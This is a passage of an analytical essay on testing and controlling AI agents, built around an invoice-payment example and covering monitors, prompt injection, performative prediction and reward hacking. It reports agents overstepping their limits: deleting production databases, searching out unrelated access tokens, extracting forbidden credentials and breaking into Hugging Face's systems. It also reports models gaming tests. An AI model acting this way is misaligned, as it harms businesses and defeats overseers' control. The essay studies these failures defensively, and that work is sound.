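The models might have been struggling with a longer text, or they might have been reacting to their own wrong answers in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models remained nearly perfect, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning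 and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering. Those versions stayed accurate at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably less of a problem for them than for the simpler models in the experiment.

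But the experiment covers only one way an error can affect later steps. The wrong totals were only words in the context, so a model could ignore them and start again. When the invoice agent saves the wrong account number, the error is in the company's database, and better reasoning won't remove it unless the agent goes back and checks. The addition task has no database to damage, and its scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it doesn't provide an estimate of *u* for real work.

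### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

METR tests agents on whole tasks, so it doesn't have to add up steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR expects an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours to complete half of the software tasks that would take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only minutes.

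Kwa and colleagues first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. Models then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

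Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of the same data. An agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The chance of success would follow *p*ᵀ, with each step equal to one minute of human time.

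Under Ord's model, any agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements were.

Later models allow a better test. On METR's curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so a β of 1 or less means a ratio of 0.25 or less. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) estimated β for many models from METR's public data, including ten leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) in the task set METR introduced in January 2026.

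| Model | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Prediction from a constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| o3 (METR's first task set) | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 (METR's first task set) | 0.29 |
| Nine of the ten leading models (January 2026 task set) | 0.25 or less |

The measured ratios are below the prediction for nine of the ten models, so agents are less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. Noise could explain a gap between 0.25 and 0.32 in one model, but it is a less likely explanation when nine models fall short. However, all ten attempted the same tasks, so a flaw in how METR timed those tasks would affect every ratio.

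Ord changed his mind in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a curve with a falling failure rate fits the data better. On this view, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao argues that this can't be inferred from METR's curve, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes, the overall success rate drops by 28% over the first ten minutes of task length but by only 10% between 40 and 50 minutes. The failure rate within each task stays constant, but by 40 minutes most of the agent's successes come from the easy tasks. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

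The choice of curve hardly matters at 50% reliability, but it matters a lot at the reliability a company would want for payments. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than three minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of three hours. Ord compares two curves that are more flexible and fit METR's data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the other. A company that lets an agent do three-hour jobs because a published test gives it a three-hour horizon has misunderstood the figure, but the company can't work out a safe length from the same test either.

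#### The newest models

The 2026 results are too uncertain to test Ord's ratio strictly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would be just under 4 hours for the central estimate and anywhere from 1.6 to 21 hours across the interval, a range so wide that few measurements could contradict it.

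The estimates are uncertain mainly because there are too few long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) said that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. Different ways of scoring those runs gave estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and The Decoder reports that METR considers none of them reliable.

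Test results also depend on the software around the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new testing software. The horizons shifted somewhat, but mostly within their earlier confidence intervals. METR left out some older models partly because they would have needed significant changes to the program that handles their tool calls. A company that relies on a published horizon but connects the model to its own tools is therefore using an agent that the published test didn't cover.

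In November 2026, METR published another update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks should reduce the uncertainty, but they take a lot of expert time to prepare. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 tasks without a failure. If an expert has to spend 16 hours on each task to establish how long it takes, that is 4,800 hours of work before the agent is tested.

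### Running the same task again

Unlike a single curve, repeated runs of the same task provide evidence of whether an agent fails because of random slips or because it can't do the task. Random slips should make it fail on only some runs, whereas an agent that can't do the task should fail on all of them.

METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who grouped attempts by model and task. In 83% of the groups, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

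An agent that has handled a certain kind of invoice several times will probably handle it again, which is reassuring for tasks that a company has tested. But repeated runs on one task mostly give the same information, so they add little to an estimate of the success rate across tasks. METR ran each of 228 tasks eight times, for a total of more than 1,800 runs. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, for example, eight runs give about as much information about that rate as 1.8 independent ones. The company would do better to test 1,000 different invoices once each than 100 invoices ten times each, unless it wants to know how consistent the agent is.

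Some inconsistency remains, which matters for recurring jobs. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average across models, it was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so a three-hour horizon would shrink to about 75 minutes.

Zhao uses the same kind of data to re-examine whether the failure rate changes during a task. In Zhao's model, a constant rate within each task would make the four-run horizon 4 times shorter. The observed horizon was only 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. For five leading models in METR's first task set, Zhao's intervals exclude a constant or falling rate. In the newer set, they do so for only three of the five models that allow the most careful comparison, and for none when Zhao uses only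 the tasks that METR timed with real people.

Zhao also offers another explanation, which is that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Telling the two explanations apart would take an experiment with the same task at several lengths. Zhao wrote the paper alone and discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, so the results need independent checking. For now, a company has no good reason to assume that an agent will finish a task well because it started well.

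### A test run has real effects

Testing the fraud model on old invoices changes nothing outside the computer. An agent under test sends emails and makes payments, so the company has to decide where those emails and payments will go.

A developer can test an agent with a simulated bank and simulated suppliers. The agent's mistakes then do no real harm, and testers can study what it does after making one. But the simulation includes only the replies that its builders thought of, and a real fraudster will send others.

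The company can also pilot the agent alongside a clerk, with the agent proposing each action and the clerk carrying out the right one. This is safe and uses real invoices, but it brings back the problem that Ross and Bagnell identified. Whenever the agent proposes a mistake, the clerk does the right thing instead, and the agent continues from there. The pilot therefore measures ε only in situations the clerk created. Even after a year of excellent results, the company would not know what the agent does after saving the wrong account number.

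A live trial with small payments avoids both problems, but any errors then involve real money. Even a simulated test can affect other systems if the agent finds a way to reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led Malakian (2026), in *AI regulation*, to ask how industry regulators would respond.

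Companies usually validate a system first and then decide what it may do. With an agent, they have to make some of those decisions before the first test. The company needs to cap what the agent can spend, restrict which systems it can reach and make sure that someone can stop it. It also needs to check how quickly its staff can respond, since *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. If the agent can make a payment in two seconds and the person monitoring the test needs a minute to stop it, the agent could make 30 payments in the meantime.

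## How can every step pass its check while the sequence breaks the rule?

In the invoice example, the agent saves a new account number on the supplier's record at step 3 and pays £18,400 into that account at step 4. The company permits each action by itself, and its rule on segregation of duties forbids only doing both for the same supplier. A per-step check therefore approves both the edit and the payment, and the money goes to the thief.

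### Why a per-step check can't express the rule

A per-step check allows or refuses each action based on that action alone. The agent can complete a sequence only if the check allows every action in it. The check therefore accepts every sequence of allowed actions, in any order and with any number of repeats.

For any one supplier, the company's rule allows an edit alone or a payment alone, but not both. Allowing each action alone requires *c*(edit) = 1 and *c*(pay) = 1. Both actions then belong to *A*, so the check also accepts an edit followed by a payment, which the rule forbids. Replacing *c* with a very capable AI model wouldn't help if the model still saw only one action at a time.

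A history-aware check needs only one stored fact per supplier, namely which of the two things the agent has already done:

| Stored fact | Agent tries to edit | Agent tries to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Allow, and store "edited" | Allow, and store "paid" |
| Edited | Allow | Refuse |
| Paid | Refuse | Allow |

Step 3 of the invoice trajectory changes the fact to "edited", so the check refuses step 4. The fact has three possible values, which fit in two bits, so a company with 2,000 suppliers would need 500 bytes to store it for all of them.

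The table leaves out when a fact expires. If it never does, after a year of payments the agent can edit almost no supplier's details. The company might reset the fact to "neither" once a clerk has phoned the supplier and confirmed the account.

The company could also use a cruder solution and take away one of the agent's two permissions, so that the agent pays suppliers and only clerks edit bank details. This per-step check prevents the fraud, but it also prevents edits that the rule would allow. If four of 400 daily invoices come with new bank details, clerks make four edits a day and the company loses little. The restriction gets expensive when the agent has a lot of both kinds of work to do.

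### One limit on each payment and another on the total

Suppose the company wants the agent to pay out no more than £100,000 in a day. A £20,000 limit on each payment won't ensure that, because software can make thousands of payments a day.

A per-payment limit of *q* allows *n* payments to total as much as *n* × *q*. To keep the total within a ceiling *Q* using only a per-step check, the company would have to set *q* at *Q*/*n*. With 400 payments a day, that limit is £250, which would block most real invoices. If the number of payments is unlimited, no value of *q* above zero can guarantee that the total stays within *Q*.

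A history-aware check stores the running total, *V*, and allows a payment of *v* only if *V* + *v* ≤ *Q*. Counted in pence, a total of up to £100,000 fits in three bytes. The data the check must store depends on the rule's exact wording. If *V* resets to zero at midnight, the agent could pay out £100,000 at 23:59 and another £100,000 two minutes later. Limiting the total paid in any 24-hour period prevents this, but the check then has to store the time and amount of each payment in that period.

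### The Brewer–Nash wall

Financial firms had a rule that depended on history long before they had AI agents. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), explained that an analyst who advises companies must not hold inside information about two competitors. Brewer and Nash group each company's files into a dataset and put the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. In their example, Oil Company A and Oil Company B are in one class and Bank A is in another.

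A new analyst may open any dataset. After opening Oil Company A's, the analyst may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's first, Oil Company A's would be blocked instead. To apply the rule, the computer records which files each person has opened in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. It grants a request if the file belongs to a dataset the person has already opened, or to a class in which the person has opened nothing.

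Security systems of the time mostly followed the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives each person a fixed clearance and each file a fixed label. Brewer and Nash showed that fixed labels can't express the wall. With three industries of three companies each, there are 27 permitted combinations, and a manager could assign one to each analyst in advance, but the analysts would then lose their free choice. If an analyst fell ill, the manager couldn't safely give that analyst's dataset to a colleague, because the labels don't record which files the colleague has already read. Segregation of duties has the same structure, where editing a supplier's record and paying that supplier form a conflict class.

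Brewer and Nash insisted that the rule apply to the human user and not to each combination of user and program, since a user could otherwise open one competitor's files with one program and another competitor's files with a second. A company that treats every run of its invoice agent as a new user creates the same loophole. The agent could edit the record on Monday and pay on Tuesday, and each run would start with a clean history.

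Information can also leak indirectly. One analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and a second may read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies something from Oil Company A's files into Bank A's, the second can read it there, even though neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash added a rule to prevent this, which forbids anyone who can read one company's confidential files from writing to another company's dataset. Under that rule, the first analyst can't write even harmless notes to Bank A's files.

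### What a monitor can enforce

History-aware checks have limits of their own. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has a full record of the run so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

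1. Each run either obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever other runs were possible.
2. Once a partial run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property. Informally, the rule forbids some bad event, and the event happens at a definite point. History-based access control falls into this class, as Basin et al. (2012) note, and so do segregation of duties and the spending ceiling. Two further rules for the invoice agent do not:

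| Rule | Per-step check | Monitor with a full history |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than £20,000 at a time | Enforces it | Enforces it |
| Don't edit and pay the same supplier | Can't | Enforces it |
| Pay no more than £100,000 in a day | Can't | Enforces it |
| Pay every genuine invoice eventually | Can't | Can't |
| Reveal nothing about one supplier's prices to another | Can't | Can't, except through a stricter rule |

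The fourth rule fails because a late payment might still come, so the agent hasn't definitely broken the rule at any step. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. A deadline of 50 steps would turn the fourth rule into a safety property. The monitor could then enforce it by halting the agent at step 49, which would technically satisfy the rule but leave the invoice unpaid.

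Schneider also found safety properties that no monitor can enforce. A 30-day deadline is violated at a definite moment, but stopping the agent can't prevent the violation because time keeps passing.

#### Information flow

The fifth rule fails the first condition. Suppose the agent reads supplier B's quote of 92p a box and then emails supplier A to ask for 90p. Whether that email reveals anything about B's price depends on what the agent would have written if B had quoted a different price. If the company had already told the agent to ask for 90p, the email would have been the same whatever B charged, so A learns nothing about B's price from it. But if the agent always asks for 2p less than the competitor's quote, A can work out B's price exactly.

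In both cases, the monitor would record the agent opening B's quote and then emailing A to ask for 90p. Any monitor of a single run has only that record, so it cannot allow the first case and refuse the second, however much history it stores.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that rules out the leak. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether a file has been read. Similarly, the company could forbid the invoice agent to email A once it has opened B's quote. This would also block harmless emails, and Schneider warns that such substitutes can have serious drawbacks. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property. Some newer agent designs label confidential data and follow the labels from step to step, which makes the stricter rule more precise.

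The stricter rule also works only if the company has listed every way to send a message. Schneider expected some of these to be deep inside a system. An agent can put text in an email, a payment reference or a calendar invitation. Similarly, the rule about bank details fails if the agent can create a new supplier with the thief's account number instead of editing the old one. Schneider also required that the monitored program be unable to change the monitor's stored facts. A company doesn't meet that requirement if it keeps the "edited" mark in a field of the supplier's record that the agent can overwrite.

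### The confused deputy

A check may also cover whether the agent is allowed to do something but not whom it is doing it for. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy traced this problem to an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

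The compiler had the right to access that file, but the customer did not. Hardy concluded that the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but no way to state which it was using for a given request. He also observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission. The engineers kept adding conditions to the rule for opening a file until it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each change either opened a new security hole or broke a program that had worked.

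Like the compiler, the invoice agent acts on requests from people who lack its authority. In this case, that is the company's authority to edit records. When the sender of the emailed note asks the agent to change the bank details, the permission system checks whether the agent may edit the record, but not whether the sender may.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one. Similarly, an approved order could come with a capability to pay a fixed amount to one account, which a stranger's email couldn't supply. Semgrep, which sells security software, recommends capabilities for agents for this reason in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

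However, the remedy works better for the compiler than for the agent. A programmer can write into the compiler which capability goes with which output, but a language model chooses its tool calls after reading everything in its context. If it holds capabilities for two suppliers' accounts, a sentence in an email may still lead it to use the wrong one, although the capabilities limit the damage to those two accounts.

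### Where the input boundary goes

The fraud model's input filter works because input crosses a clear boundary. An invoice arrives once, before the model runs, and its contents go into fields. The model treats whatever a thief types in the amount field as an amount.

An agent gets new input at every step, and all of it enters the context alongside the company's own instructions, so a filter on the first request checks only a small part of what the agent reads. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, and the text works on the agent as an instruction. Schneier and Raghavan credit the programmer Simon Willison with identifying prompt injection in 2022 and with observing that it is caused by the architecture, not by weak filters. A language model processes all text in the same way, and nothing in it reliably marks which words carry authority.

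The company could filter every tool result as well. If the filter catches 99% of malicious texts and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Some texts are also impossible to classify from their wording. A note that a supplier has changed banks reads the same whether the supplier or a thief sends it, and the difference is who owns the account.

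That note could also fool a clerk, because it is a lie. Prompt injection adds a failure that clerks rarely suffer. A clerk who reads "pay this today" in a stranger's email knows that the stranger isn't the boss, but an agent receives the boss's instructions and the stranger's email in the same text and may confuse them.

Once outside text has influenced one step, checks on later steps may have nothing to detect, as with the payment at step 4. Schneier and Raghavan point out that even a summary of a contaminated conversation is also contaminated.

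A rule against this would require that payments not depend on what strangers write. This is an information-flow rule like the price rule, but it controls untrusted text coming in instead of secrets getting out. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused-deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and relate it to this second kind of rule, which computer scientists call information-flow integrity. Schneider's result therefore applies here too, and a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead. It might refuse any change of bank details after the agent has read an outside email, unless a clerk has confirmed the new account by telephone. Many accounts departments already follow that procedure.

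Schneier and Raghavan are more pessimistic. They suggest that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's language models, and that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. They may well be right about prompt injection, but the claim about foundations goes too far. One reader of their essay replied that shops and hospitals work reasonably well even though their staff are fallible. Companies invented segregation of duties because any one employee might be dishonest.

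### Three deletions in 2026

None of the following cases involved an attacker. In each, an agent deleted production data (the live data a business or website runs on) using access its owner had given it or left within its reach.

#### DataTalks.Club, February

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free data engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026), he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file.

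To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, although the agent had recommended keeping them apart. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. The events then ran as follows:

1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent.
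2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. He copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it, and it replaced the current one.
4. The agent proposed to delete the duplicates with a single Terraform command, "destroy", because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead.

The command deleted everything on the list, which since step 3 had described the live course platform. This erased two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups.

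The controls were Grigorev's supervision, which had worked at step 1, and the nightly backups. He assumed that "destroy" would remove only the duplicates and that the backups would survive the loss of the database. AWS found a copy he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. The outage lasted a day, and his cloud bill rose by about 10% to cover faster support.

By Grigorev's account, the small setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) blamed explains the duplicates but not the deletion. If the newer state file had still been in place, "destroy" would have removed only what the agent had just created. Replacing that file was harmless until somebody ran "destroy". Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

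#### PocketOS, April

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used that token to make a single call, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

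PocketOS had three controls, and all three failed. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and assumed it could do nothing else, but it could also delete volumes. The backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no booking. Crane went back to a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data. Railway also began delaying deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its website already did.

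Crane emphasized the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and the record of the call is much better evidence. A language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what led to the action.

#### A test database that wasn't, July

The third case comes from a press report rather than from the owner. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. The remaining control was the backups, which restored only part of the data. Antipov's lesson is about the risks of unrestricted access rights, but a more basic assumption had failed, which was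 that the agent was connected to the database it was supposed to be working on.

These are cases that somebody chose to make public, so they don't show how often agents delete data by mistake.

### Were these ordinary failures of access management?

Many engineers blame these incidents on the people and tools involved rather than on the agents. Grigorev called the incident his own fault. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum), a thread on Railway's help forum, one user replied that people who don't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) argues that such cases are failures of tools and not of agents, but it appeared on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools and has an interest in that conclusion. Still, people and scripts deleted production databases long before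 agents existed, and most of the repairs after these incidents were ordinary. Grigorev, for example, turned on deletion protection, stored separate backups and began testing every night that he could restore them.

For PocketOS, this reply is mostly right. If the token had covered only web addresses, Railway's system would have refused the deletion, and a per-step check would have been enough. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Plushcap's summary of Railway's own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the token as having account-wide scope and mentions a need to make the choice of scope clearer, which suggests that narrower tokens existed. The fix is a narrower permission whichever account is correct.

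The agent did add the search for a token. Leaving a powerful token in an unrelated file is fairly safe if everyone who might find it sticks to their task. A sponsored post by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, describes a test in which an agent extracted credentials it wasn't permitted to use from a computer's memory to finish its task. The post recommends a policy check on every call at run time. That would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but it might not have stopped Grigorev's, because he had given the agent the job of deleting things.

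Ordinary access management could also have saved Grigorev's database, if he had kept the new website's setup separate, as the agent recommended, and given the agent access only to that setup. A company can separate test systems from live ones, or one site from another, in advance, and it can enforce that separation without a record of what the agent has done. The deletions are therefore good evidence that people give agents more access than the agents need, but weaker evidence that per-step checks can't work.

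The case against per-step checks rests on the proof, which concerns rules for which no such boundary exists. For example, no set of fixed permissions can keep an agent's payments under £100,000 a day and still let it pay ordinary invoices. Whether to call the remedy access management is partly a question of terminology, since Brewer and Nash were also writing about access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a move from access control to "action control", which checks what an agent may do at each tool call. This is still a per-step check if the policy is only a list of permitted actions, but the proposed design also includes budgets, which require a record of past actions.

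Grigorev took the crude solution and stopped letting his agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and carries out every deletion himself. This protects the database but leaves him with the work he had wanted to hand over.

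## What happens to a control when the system adapts to feedback?

A history-aware check would refuse the payment to the thief at step 4, but the refusal would not end the task. The agent would receive an error message and use it to choose its next action. It might ask a clerk what to do, but it might also create a new supplier with the thief's account number, or wait for the "edited" mark to expire and then pay. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the agent's credentials failed and it searched for a token that worked.

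In a closed loop, the agent receives a control's response as another input, so the company can't predict a control's effect from behaviour it measured before adding the control. Suppose the agent edits and pays the same supplier in 50 of 10,000 test tasks, and the company adds the check expecting to prevent all 50 breaches. If the agent finds another route in 20 of those cases, the check prevents only 30 breaches, and the other 20 happen by a route the company has never tested.

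### Predictions that change the outcome

Input-output systems have a slower version of this problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and analyzes how they affect the usual way of measuring error.

Let θ be the model's parameters, *Z* a case (an applicant's details and whether the applicant defaulted) and ℓ(*Z*; θ) the loss from the model's prediction in that case. Ordinary validation assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it *D*(θ). The average loss that the bank will experience is then the performative risk:

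PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θ)

The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution. The bank's old records come from the distribution under its previous model, so testing a new model on them gives the error it would have if the old model still set the interest rates. A larger sample of old records doesn't correct that.

Banks usually respond by retraining on newer data. Each new model minimises the loss on the data that the last one produced:

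θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θₜ)

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add half a point to the default rate.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Default rate once the bank acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
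| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss function curves upwards at least as steeply as γ, and its slope changes no faster than β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, which uses squared error, γ equals β and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If each point of predicted risk added a full point to the default rate, the predictions would climb until they reached 100%.

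Retraining can also alternate between two wrong predictions, as another of their examples shows when applied to invoice fraud. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an invoice with new bank details is fraudulent. If the estimate is 50% or more, the company phones the supplier to check every such invoice, and the thieves give up. If it is lower, nobody phones, and thieves send so many of these invoices that, for simplicity, we can assume all of them are fraudulent. So when the model predicts 0%, every such invoice is a fraud. The company retrains the model to predict 100%, the thieves leave, and the next retraining brings the prediction back to 0%. Each new model fits its training data perfectly but is as wrong as possible about the invoices that follow.

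A model can have a large error even when the company gets the result it wants. When the model predicts 100% and no thief appears, the forecast is wrong but the phone calls have worked. A stable model can also give a bad result. The bank's final prediction of 20% is accurate because the bank's own interest rates have doubled the defaults. Predicting 0% for everyone would give a smaller average squared error, 0.10 instead of 0.16, since fewer borrowers would default.

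Later work extended these results. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which retraining a neural network settles on one model, and a case in which it alternates between two models forever. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami show that retraining settles for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds.

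This kind of feedback is familiar, and the EU AI Act has a clause on it, but the mathematics Perdomo and colleagues use to describe it fits agents badly. They assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whenever the bank uses it. An agent that stores notes breaks this assumption, as does a thief who remembers last month's refusals.

### Scores that an agent can learn from

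Companies measure their agents' work, and the agents often see the measurements. Suppose the invoice agent can see how many invoices it has closed each day. Waiting for a clerk to phone the supplier lowers that number. The agent closes a few doubtful invoices without waiting for the call, sees the number rise and stores a note that this works. It then closes more invoices and pays more thieves, although nobody has changed the model.

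Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Researchers mostly studied it in training, where the score changes the model's parameters. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, where a feedback loop can lead a language model to increase both its target measure and harmful side effects without any retraining.

*COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code over several attempts, gave models programming tasks with some incorrect tests. The models could edit their own code but not the tests. Even the latest ones still showed considerable in-context reward hacking, changing their code to suit the wrong feedback. The result is slightly ambiguous, because a model that fails a test can't be sure whether the test or its own understanding is wrong, and a human programmer might well have trusted the test too.

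*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives clearer evidence of how the behaviour develops over time. In its experiments, models played text games containing exploits whose use could be verified. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of games, keeping the context from one game to the next. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, to discover an exploit, but once a model had used one, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this set-up, so persistent context doesn't always lead to hacking.

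This pattern complicates validation. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering an exploit in each task and always repeats it afterwards. A tester who clears the context before every task will find a hacking rate of 5%, which is correct only for the agent's first task. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks in use, there is an 87% chance that it is exploiting the flaw by its fortieth task.

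### High prices without an agreement

Cartel law is a control that depends heavily on how rivals behave without feedback from fast-moving software. It generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a US price-fixing case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires proof of an agreement, or "meeting of the minds". The standard example of a gap in this rule is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road that silently match each other's prices. Both end up charging more without having agreed to anything.

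The gap matters little if rivals usually need to talk to keep prices high, because talking leaves evidence. Pricing software that adjusts to a competitor's prices may keep them high without any communication. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* notes that connecting two open-loop systems can form a closed loop. The market connects two pricing agents, even if each firm has tested only its own.

#### What the experiments found

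Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this could happen with Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error how much long-term profit each action brings. Their algorithms had no instruction to collude and could not communicate. After enough practice, they kept prices above the competitive level by answering a price cut with cuts of their own, then raising prices again over several periods.

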